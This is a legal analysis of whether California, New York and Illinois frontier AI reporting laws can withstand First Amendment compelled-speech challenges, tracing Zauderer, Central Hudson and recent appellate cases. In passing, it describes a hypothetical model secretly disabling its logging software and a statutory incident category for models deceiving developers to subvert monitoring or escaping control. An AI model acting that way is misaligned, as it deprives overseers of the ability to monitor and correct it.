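# Can Mandatory Dangerous-Capability Reports Survive Compelled Speech Challenges?

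## What must AI developers report, and under which laws?

Frontier AI reporting laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they guard against catastrophe, summarise their risk assessments of each new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois now have laws that copy much of its wording. All three require companies to make statements they might have preferred to keep private or phrase differently. Lawyers call statements required by the government compelled speech.

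When a state orders a company to publish information about its products, it regulates what the company says. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee of the US Constitution, therefore applies. A judge then has to decide how strictly to examine the law, which depends largely on what kind of speech the law demands.

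### The documents

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. For example, an evaluator might ask a model a hundred questions about growing and handling a dangerous virus, and compare its score with the scores of trained virologists. The score is a test result, meaning a measurement from a stated test under stated conditions. A developer who concludes from a high score that the model makes an attack more likely is making a risk judgement, which also depends on premises about who will use the model, how much laboratory skill a written test leaves out, and how well the safeguards hold.

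A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. These frameworks typically rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might commit that once a model can give a chemistry graduate substantial help towards making a nerve agent, it will release the model only with filters on chemistry questions and tighter security around the weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model).

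The system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. In the virus example, the card might give the model's score, report that an outside laboratory repeated the test, and conclude that the model remains below the framework's threshold. A short passage like that mixes a measurement, a fact about procedure and a risk judgement, and much of the legal difficulty comes from such mixtures.

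An incident report is a required notice that a specified harmful or dangerous event involving a model has occurred. Suppose a developer discovers that a model used inside the company has secretly disabled its logging software in a way that suggests a much greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would have to send the state the date of the event, a short description, and its reasons for thinking the event meets the legal definition.

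Large developers were publishing frameworks and system cards before any state required them to. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged this practice but found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It wanted reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The law does make reporting mandatory, but whether the reports will be standardized or objective is more doubtful, because each developer largely chooses its own methods.

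### Three laws with one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley). The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows California's, often word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

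The third statute is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, the law firm Akerman reported in June 2026, and has since become law. The three statutes are similar enough that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national compliance standard.

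All three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies exceed both thresholds.

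The laws also share a definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form.

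The comparison below follows the enacted texts, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same |
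| Published | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; also a summary and redacted copy of a yearly outside audit |
| Sent to the state and exempt from public records law | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | Same | Same |
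| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same |
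| Maximum civil penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | Same as New York |

Several details matter for a free speech challenge and do not fit into a table.

The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general cannot seek million-dollar fines against it. Akerman describes the Illinois law as applying only to large developers, which misreads the text but is close to right about who risks those fines.

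A safety framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, its cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. None of the laws fixes a capability threshold, so each developer sets its own. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Failure to follow the framework is itself a violation. The same document is subject to a duty to publish, which regulates speech, and a duty to comply, which regulates conduct.

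In its transparency report, every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A developer may put all of this in a system card.

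Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, which meets the objection to publishing them, but the statutes require a further statement for any redaction. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected material, and must keep the full version for five years.

The Illinois Act gives no separate start date for its transparency reports. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, and Akerman groups the reports with them. Read literally, however, the subsection on reports applies from the day the Act takes effect, a year earlier, when Illinois will not yet require the framework under which a developer is supposed to have assessed its model. A company that already has a California framework could still comply.

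New York's requirements could also grow. The state office that administers the RAISE Act may make rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would go well beyond disclosure, adding independent audits and possible limits on computing resources.

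### What stays with the state

California's division between public and confidential reporting was a late compromise. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure. Developers would instead send summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

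Incident reports are confidential too, in that they are exempt from disclosure under public records law. The agencies may share them with other parts of government. The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

New York's version appears to contain a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts from public records law the internal-use assessments that developers file under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The drafters probably copied the cross-reference from California's law, which places the duty among its publication requirements. A court would very likely still apply the exemption to these assessments, as the legislature intended, because the same section requires the office to provide a confidential channel for filing them.

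### Results, judgements and policies

Courts are kinder to laws that make a company state facts than to laws that make it state opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold accordingly advise legislators to write disclosure duties that elicit facts rather than judgements. Sorted on that basis, the duties in the three laws look like this:

| Duty | What the developer has to state | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Product facts | Yes |
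| Safety framework | Its own policy | Yes |
| Justification for changing the framework | Its own policy, with reasons | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Risk judgement | Yes |
| Summary of the results of those assessments | Test results, risk judgement or both | Yes |
| Role of outside evaluators; other steps under the framework | Facts about how it carried out its policy | Yes |
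| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Risk judgement | No |
| Incident report | Facts about an event, and a judgement that the event qualifies | No |
| Audit report (Illinois only) | An outside auditor's judgement of its compliance | Yes, with redactions |

None of the statutes names a particular test or requires a score. Measurements enter the public report mainly through one phrase, "the results of those assessments", which refers to assessments of catastrophic risk, not of capability as such. The wording arguably lets a developer summarise its results with a page of scores, or just state that it assessed the model and found the risk acceptable, which would be a risk judgement with no measurements.

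Akerman, writing about Illinois, describes the required disclosures as "descriptions of internal processes and external events, not ideological positions". That description fits the frameworks and most of an incident report. It fits the risk summaries less well, because a conclusion about the chance of mass death is neither a process nor an event. It helps the states that the developer reaches that conclusion by its own method, under a framework it wrote, and that the statutes don't prescribe the conclusion. But the state does choose the subject by defining catastrophic risk.

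Incident reports also require some judgement. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer could agree with every fact in the log files and still dispute whether the deception demonstrates that increase in risk.

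Illinois's audit report differs from the other required disclosures because the developer must publish someone else's opinion of the company. The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe material deviations and recommend improvements. The company may redact the report on the usual grounds, but not because it disagrees with the auditor.

All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This prohibition restricts speech rather than compelling it, but it applies to whatever the developer writes to meet its other duties.

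### How a challenge would run

A company that objects to a disclosure law usually sues before it has to publish, because it cannot take back a document that competitors and journalists have already read. It sues the official who enforces the law, here the state attorney general, and asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm in the meantime that a later judgment could not repair, which side would suffer more hardship from the decision, and what the public interest requires. In free speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the matter, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm.

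A judge's interim order blocking a law or letting it stand may be reversed after trial. But either side can appeal the order at once, so appeals courts often settle the important legal questions before anyone has gathered much evidence. The order also has practical effects. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, complains in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions would leave such laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models grow more capable.

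The challenger also has to choose between a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all or most of its applications, and an as-applied challenge, which attacks its application to one party. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made facial challenges on free speech grounds harder. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A company challenging all of SB 53 would therefore have to address the required disclosure of release dates and supported languages, which hardly anyone could object to, as well as the risk summaries. It would do better to challenge only the summaries. The California and New York laws both contain severability clauses, under which the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes down one provision.

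A developer might bring an as-applied challenge if the attorney general rejected its system card because it gave test scores but declined to draw a conclusion about risk. The court could then rule on that demand without deciding what the law may require of everyone else. The developer may have to wait, though, because such a case is easiest to bring once the state has made its demand clear.

As of 5 December 2026, no free speech challenge is known against SB 53, which has been in effect for eleven months, or the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect. No challenge to SB 315 is known either, but the evidence dates from June 2026, when Akerman discussed a compelled speech suit only as a possibility. The nearest case is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law. Transformer reported in July that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine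 all three frontier laws.

The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the laws are sound. Some of the companies best placed to sue do not want to. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to Akerman. xAI has been willing to sue, challenging AB 2013 and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state repealed before it took effect. Akerman does not expect courts to engage seriously with the Illinois law before mid-2027.

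## What tests do courts apply when the state makes a company speak?

A judge hearing a challenge to one of these laws would first ask whether the law makes the company speak, and then whether that speech is commercial. If the speech is commercial, the judge would decide whether the Zauderer test or the stricter Central Hudson test applies, and then whether the state has proved what that test requires. If it isn't commercial, the law faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

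### Strict scrutiny is the starting point

The leading modern case on required disclosures is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required notices from crisis pregnancy centres, which offer pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state provided free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and give a number to call. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no medical licence. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment.

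Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a law requiring someone to deliver a particular message changes the content of what that person says. The law is therefore "content-based", and courts presume it is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. In practice, the interest must be of the highest importance, and the state must have no way of serving it that burdens speech less.

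Taken literally, that reasoning covers nearly every label and warning in the country. Justice Stephen Breyer made this point in dissent, arguing that the reasoning could put much of securities and consumer protection law at risk. He even worried about rules that require hospitals to tell parents about child car seats and building owners to post signs showing where the stairs are.

The majority recognised two exceptions. States may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech. They may also regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring doctors to explain the risks of an operation before the patient consents. A company's public report is not part of any such procedure, so a state defending an AI reporting law would rely mainly on the commercial speech exception.

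The notice for licensed clinics fitted neither exception. It described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and one of those services was abortion, which Thomas called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". But the majority did not apply strict scrutiny, because it found that the notice would fail even an intermediate test. The law left out most of California's nearly 1,000 community clinics without explanation, and the state could have advertised its own programmes. *NIFLA* is therefore strong authority that strict scrutiny is the starting point for compelled speech, but weaker authority on how courts should treat an ordinary business disclosure that does not qualify for the most lenient test.

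### Commercial speech and the Central Hudson test

The intermediate test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the 1973 fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. After the shortage eased, it kept the ban to conserve energy, and one company sued.

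The Court described commercial speech both as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and the audience and as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the first description was too broad, since it might cover a union leader's call to strike, and that the second might be too narrow. Courts still disagree about where commercial speech ends, and a safety report posted on a developer's website is close to that boundary.

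The Court gave two reasons for protecting commercial speech less than other speech. Sellers know their products and markets well enough to check the accuracy of what they say, and because they speak for profit, regulation is unlikely to silence them unintentionally. The First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it gives buyers information, so the state may ban misleading advertisements outright.

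If the speech is truthful and concerns a lawful activity, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. New York's advertising ban met the first two requirements. Energy conservation was plainly a substantial interest, and the Court accepted that advertising increases demand because the company would be unlikely to fight the ban if it didn't expect advertising to raise sales. The ban failed the last requirement because it also stopped the company from promoting heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would be ineffective.

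The Court later softened that last requirement in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), holding that a reasonable fit is enough and the state need not choose the least restrictive means. Otherwise the test has changed little. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Central Hudson Gas and Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* describes it as the standard in virtually all commercial speech cases.

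*Central Hudson* concerned a ban, but the Court suggested milder rules, including a requirement that electricity advertisements include information about the efficiency and expense of the service offered. Five years later, the Court adopted a separate test for disclosure requirements of that kind.

### The Zauderer test

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised in 36 newspapers to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement, which brought in 106 clients, included a drawing of the device, told readers that it might not be too late to sue, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It did not mention that they might still have to pay court costs, which most non-lawyers do not distinguish from legal fees.

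Ohio reprimanded the lawyer for the drawing, the legal advice and the omission. The Court rejected the first two grounds and upheld the third. Ohio had to meet the Central Hudson test to justify punishing him for the drawing, and it failed because it offered no evidence for its claim that pictures might manipulate readers in ways regulators could not police. For the omission, Ohio had only to show that the required disclosure was reasonably related to preventing deception. It needed no survey of readers, because the Court thought it obvious that many would be misled.

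The Court treated the two so differently because the advertiser had little to lose from disclosure. The disclosure rule required the lawyer to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services, but did not stop him from saying anything. The Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". The Court also said that a challenger cannot defeat a disclosure rule just by imagining a milder alternative or pointing out that the rule addresses only part of the problem, although these objections often succeed under stricter tests. Even so, a disclosure requirement that is unjustified or unduly burdensome can violate the First Amendment.

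The U.S. Supreme Court (2010) applied the Zauderer test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States*. Congress had required firms that advertise help with debts to call themselves "debt relief agencies" and to state that they help people file for bankruptcy. The Milavetz law firm disliked the label and argued for the Central Hudson test. The Court chose the Zauderer test because the rule targeted misleading advertisements, which promised relief from debt without mentioning bankruptcy, and because it required speech without restricting any. The government had no evidence that Milavetz's own advertisements were misleading, but examples of such advertisements in the congressional record were enough. Firms could also adapt the wording to their circumstances, which helped the government's case.

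States sometimes lose under this test. In *NIFLA*, the Court assumed that the *Zauderer* test applied to the notice for unlicensed centres and still found that the notice probably failed. It held that the state must prove that a disclosure is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, and that the harm must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical". California had no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics. The notice also imposed a heavy burden. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. Because the Court decided this on a request for a preliminary injunction, a state may need its evidence ready at the start of a case.

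The table sets out what each test requires.

| | Zauderer test | Central Hudson test | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Other commercial speech | Most other compelled speech |
| State interest | Preventing deception; many courts accept other interests | Substantial | Compelling |
| Link between law and interest | Reasonable relationship to a real harm | Direct advancement | Narrow tailoring |
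| Limit on the law's reach | Not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Not more extensive than necessary, which now means a reasonable fit | No less restrictive law would work |
| Who carries the burden | The state | The state | The state |

### How far does the Zauderer test reach?

The Supreme Court has upheld disclosures under the lenient Zauderer test in two cases, and in both the state was correcting misleading advertisements. But the frontier AI laws require a developer to publish its safety framework even if it has never advertised its models as safe. Judges and litigants disagree about whether Zauderer covers such disclosures, and about which test applies if it does not.

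On the broadest view, the Zauderer test is the general rule for factual disclosures by businesses, and preventing deception is one of several interests that can justify them. The best argument for this view comes from the Court's own reasoning. If a seller has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact about its product, that interest doesn't grow because the state wants the fact disclosed to protect public health. Several federal appeals courts take this view. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit applied the test to new health warnings on cigarette packets, which it found factual and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in November 2024, with no noted dissent, according to a *Brief of Amici Curiae* in later litigation over the same warnings. That refusal set no precedent, but it left the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place.

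States also favour the broad view. In *ACA International et al v. Fulford Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Colorado argued that the Zauderer test governs a rule requiring accurate, objective information about state law. The court had not adopted this position when Colorado filed the motion in July.

Supporters of the broad view can also cite a sentence in *NIFLA*. Thomas wrote that the majority was not casting doubt on long-accepted warnings about health and safety, or on "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". Neither category mentions deception. AI reports are too new to fall into the first, so a state would have to show that they belong in the second. Breyer thought, probably correctly, that the passage was more likely to invite litigation than to limit it, because the majority never explained how to tell which disclosures it protects.

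The narrowest view confines the Zauderer test to correcting deceptive advertisements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued for this view in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2024), which supported X Corp.'s challenge to a California law on social media companies' moderation reports. The Chamber's best evidence is Zauderer's holding, which refers to the state's interest in preventing deception of consumers. The Chamber also cited *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to compulsory payments for advertising because the payments were not needed to keep advertisements from misleading people. This limit is sensible because a lawyer who advertises "no legal fees" has chosen to speak and has told half the story, so the state can make him tell the rest, but that reasoning doesn't cover a company that has said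 nothing.

The Chamber combined two limits on the lenient Zauderer test that a court could separate. The law must aim to prevent deception, and the disclosure must be made in advertising or at the point of sale. The second limit matters because the Ninth Circuit had already applied Zauderer to a Berkeley ordinance that made shops tell customers about federal guidelines on mobile phone radiation, and the Chamber explained that case by the fact that the disclosure came at the point of sale. A judge could accept public safety as a sufficient purpose and still refuse to apply the test to a report that no customer sees when buying access to a model.

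Sokhansanj and Arnold describe limiting *Zauderer* to the prevention of deception as a minority position. *NIFLA* also gives some reason to doubt that limit, because the Court declined to decide what kind of state interest could support a notice like the one for unlicensed centres, when it could easily have said that only preventing deception counts. But by not deciding, the Court also left the narrow view open. Thomas had gone further in *Milavetz*, writing separately that he doubted the premise of the *Zauderer* test and would be willing to reconsider it. No other justice joined him, though he wrote the majority opinion in *NIFLA* eight years later.

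The standard for disclosures that fall outside the Zauderer test is disputed. In notes from an event held by Yale Law School's Abrams Institute, Tushnet (2019) recorded the question of whether strict scrutiny or Central Hudson applies, with menu calories as the example. The Chamber's answer was strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that other courts treat the Zauderer test as an exception within the Central Hudson framework, so a commercial disclosure that doesn't qualify for the exception gets intermediate review. Some courts avoid the dispute by applying the Central Hudson test first and upholding the law if it passes.

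The exception view has considerable logic behind it. The Court gave commercial speech less protection because a company knows its product better than anyone and has a profit motive to keep talking. Both reasons still hold when a required statement about the product contains some opinion, so it would be strange to jump from the most lenient test straight to the harshest because one condition of the *Zauderer* test is missing. The argument's weakness is that *Central Hudson* itself was about a ban, and the Supreme Court has never clearly explained how that test's steps should work for a compelled disclosure.

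Judge Jesus Bernal took a version of this middle course in March 2026, when he refused xAI's request to block California's training data law. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he suggested the disclosures might well be purely factual and uncontroversial, but applied Central Hudson rather than the Zauderer test because he thought the case was too far removed from misleading advertising.

The broad view still has the most support in the appeals courts, and courts have continued to apply the Zauderer test in ordinary business cases since *NIFLA*. The Ninth Circuit (2020), for example, used it to affirm the dismissal of a company's challenge to California disclosure rules. But a state defending a new kind of report should also prepare the evidence that the Central Hudson test requires, because the Supreme Court remains free to adopt any of the three views.

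### One calorie count, three tests

A rule about restaurant menus shows how much can depend on the choice of test. New York City required roughly a tenth of its restaurants, mostly chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, to post calorie counts on their menus. A trade association of more than 7,000 restaurants challenged the rule before the Second Circuit in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2009). JURIST's *Second Circuit upholds NYC law requiring restaurants to display calorie information* (2009) reported that the owners objected to telling customers that calories should take priority over other information about their food. The court upheld the rule. The city's announcement of the win quoted the judges, who called the rule a "simple factual disclosure" that was reasonably related to the goal of combating obesity.

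Suppose a city rule makes a restaurant chain print "540 calories" next to a burger. Under the Zauderer test, the city should win easily. The number measures the chain's own product, is true whatever anyone thinks about dieting, and takes little space to print. The menu doesn't say that calories matter, though the owners may be right that the city is implying it. The city need not prove that diners will eat less, and it does not matter much if nine in ten restaurants are exempt.

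Under the Central Hudson test, the same rule would depend on evidence. Obesity is a substantial concern, but the city would have to show that posting the numbers directly helps to reduce it. Studies finding that diners ignored the figures would be a serious problem. The chain would also propose milder rules, such as a leaflet at the counter, and ask why the city had exempted most restaurants. It might add that the city could run its own healthy-eating campaign, an argument that worked against California in *NIFLA*. The city has a better answer than California had, because California was advertising its own programmes, whereas here the chain has the information about its food. The city could well win, but it would need a good evidentiary record.

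Under strict scrutiny the city would almost certainly lose. It would have to persuade the judge that informing diners about calories is a compelling interest and that nothing less intrusive would work. The chain could propose sending its figures to the city to publish. The city would still be compelling the chain to provide information, but not to put the city's chosen fact on its own menu. The exemption for nine restaurants in ten, harmless under the Zauderer test, would become strong evidence that the city did not consider the problem urgent.

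In the Chamber's view, the city could not rely on the Zauderer test unless the menu was misleading without calorie counts. A menu that lists only dishes and prices doesn't mislead anyone about calories.

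## Is a frontier safety report commercial speech?

A frontier safety report is harder to classify as commercial speech than a restaurant menu is, because much of the report concerns dangers to people who may never use the model. If a court decides that such a report isn't commercial speech, the state will probably have to defend its law under strict scrutiny.

### Proposing a sale or informing a buyer

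Litigants rely on two definitions of commercial speech. The narrow one covers speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as "I will sell you this car for $20,000". The broad one also covers information about a product or a sale that reaches buyers or potential buyers. A crash-test rating in a carmaker's yearly filing with a regulator fits the broad definition. Whether it fits the narrow one depends on how literally a judge reads the word "propose".

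xAI defends the narrow definition in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices. A brief on the other side of xAI's own appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech extends beyond proposals.

The Supreme Court gave judges some guidance for close cases in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which Judge Lucy Koh summarises in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). A contraceptive manufacturer wanted to mail unsolicited pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. It argued that the educational material gave the pamphlets full First Amendment protection. The Court disagreed because the pamphlets referred to particular products, the company had an economic motive for mailing them, and it conceded that they were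 advertisements. Judges now consider these three factors in other cases, though the Court said that speech can be commercial without all three. It also held that a company doesn't gain full protection for an advertisement by linking its product to a public debate.

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, had moved beyond the narrow definition before it decided *Stolfi*. The court treats speech as commercial if it "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction". It had applied commercial speech rules to a San Francisco ordinance requiring landlords to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout, and to Berkeley's notice about mobile phone radiation. Neither notice proposed a sale or really stated the terms of one. Koh concluded that a notice can qualify by giving the parties information about the transaction.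 Most of a system card would qualify only on that broader reading. A model's score on virology questions isn't a term of sale, but it gives customers some information about what they are buying.

### Two California reporting laws that failed

In 2024, the same three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against California on the reporting duties in two challenges to its reporting laws, which they had heard on the same day.

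The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use. The report had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from the way the business managed data, and the business had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks. The state argued that the First Amendment did not apply to these confidential reports. The court held that it did, because businesses had to "opine on potential harm to children" and decide what material might be harmful, which made them censors for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports satisfied none of the three *Bolger* factors and required opinions on controversial public issues as well as on the businesses' own services. The requirement failed.

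That report resembles a catastrophic risk assessment. Both require a company to examine its own product, judge how it might hurt people, and describe what it will do about the danger. They differ mainly in the kind of harm. The judges were worried about harm from speech, such as what children might read, and about California using companies to police that speech. A nerve agent attack is physical harm, and a law about it doesn't obviously make anyone a censor. A developer could reply that a chatbot's instructions for making the agent are also speech, but that argument is weaker for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

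*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to file their terms of service with the state attorney general, who would publish them. The companies also had to report whether and how those terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and to give figures on enforcement. The court thought the terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that the reports on content categories were not, because they made a company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State" and implicitly reveal its opinion of how it should moderate. The reports were not advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive to publish them.

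A company could answer "not applicable" for any category its terms did not cover. The court observed that even this answer would expose the company to criticism for moderating too little. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the category report provisions.

### Oregon's drug price reports

Oregon won the next case, which challenged a 2018 state law on prescription drug prices. The law applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, and whose price rose by at least 10 percent in a year. Manufacturers must report sales revenue, profits, production and marketing costs, the ten highest prices paid in other countries, and the factors that contributed to the increase. A state agency publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers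 of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, objected mainly to explaining the price increases. A trial judge struck down the reporting requirement, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision two to one in August 2025.

Koh, writing for the majority, described the reports as "product-specific economic information" about drugs available for purchase and reasoned that this information has no expressive meaning outside a sale. People argue about hate speech whether or not they use X, but it makes little sense to discuss a drug's distribution costs apart from its sale. She also thought a manufacturer could list the reasons for a price increase as historical fact, without giving an opinion. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a sufficient answer, if true.

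Koh admitted that the *Bolger* factors fit such reports badly. A filing with a state agency is not an advertisement, and a company usually submits one because the law requires it to. But she thought it would be odd to protect a statement more strongly in a yearly filing than in a television advertisement. The court classified the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under the *Central Hudson* test, without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test applied. It also rejected PhRMA's claim that publishing trade secrets would take property without compensation.

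Koh would have preferred not to ask whether reports to the government are commercial speech. She thought a law requiring such reports should face strict scrutiny only if it makes the company express a political or ideological position. She pointed out that the Eighth Circuit had rejected a compelled speech challenge to a tax form on which a lawyer had to identify people who paid in cash. Charities' public tax returns are another example, since they are plainly useful but hard to call commercial. This approach could help a state defend an AI report that has no connection with a sale. But Koh left open whether *X Corp.* ruled it out, because Oregon won either way, and later judges may decline to follow her approach.

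Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting, accepted that Oregon could probably require basic marketing information, such as past prices, revenue and time on the market, but he thought explaining a price was different. He asked whether someone buying a Ford pickup would expect the dealer to reveal headquarters' estimates of competitors' prices and its forecasts of tariffs and tax credits. In his view, sellers don't normally propose a sale by disclosing their reasoning. Bea agreed with Koh that filing a report with the government doesn't make a price any less commercial, but he didn't think a company's strategy becomes commercial speech just because it concerns a price.

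Bea also thought drug prices were plainly political, citing a 2024 Gallup survey in which 47 percent of respondents ranked lower drug costs among the most important issues for their vote. He argued that the majority had effectively overruled *X Corp.*, because AB 587 also required companies to report facts about their existing policies. This objection is strong because the court in *X Corp.* found an implied opinion in answers that were factual on their face. Koh's distinction therefore depends heavily on how political the subject is, and judges can easily disagree about that. They are likely to disagree about AI risk, which is both a technical question about products and a dispute about how much danger society should accept.

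### The petition to the Supreme Court

PhRMA asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to review the decision. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, PhRMA argues that the Ninth Circuit replaced the usual test with one that lets states compel almost any statement about a product. Oregon waived its right to respond. The docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), No. 25-1018, records that xAI filed its supporting brief on 26 March and that the Court requested a response from Oregon four days later. Oregon filed its response on 28 May, according to a letter to the Court from PhRMA's lawyer, Kedem (2026).

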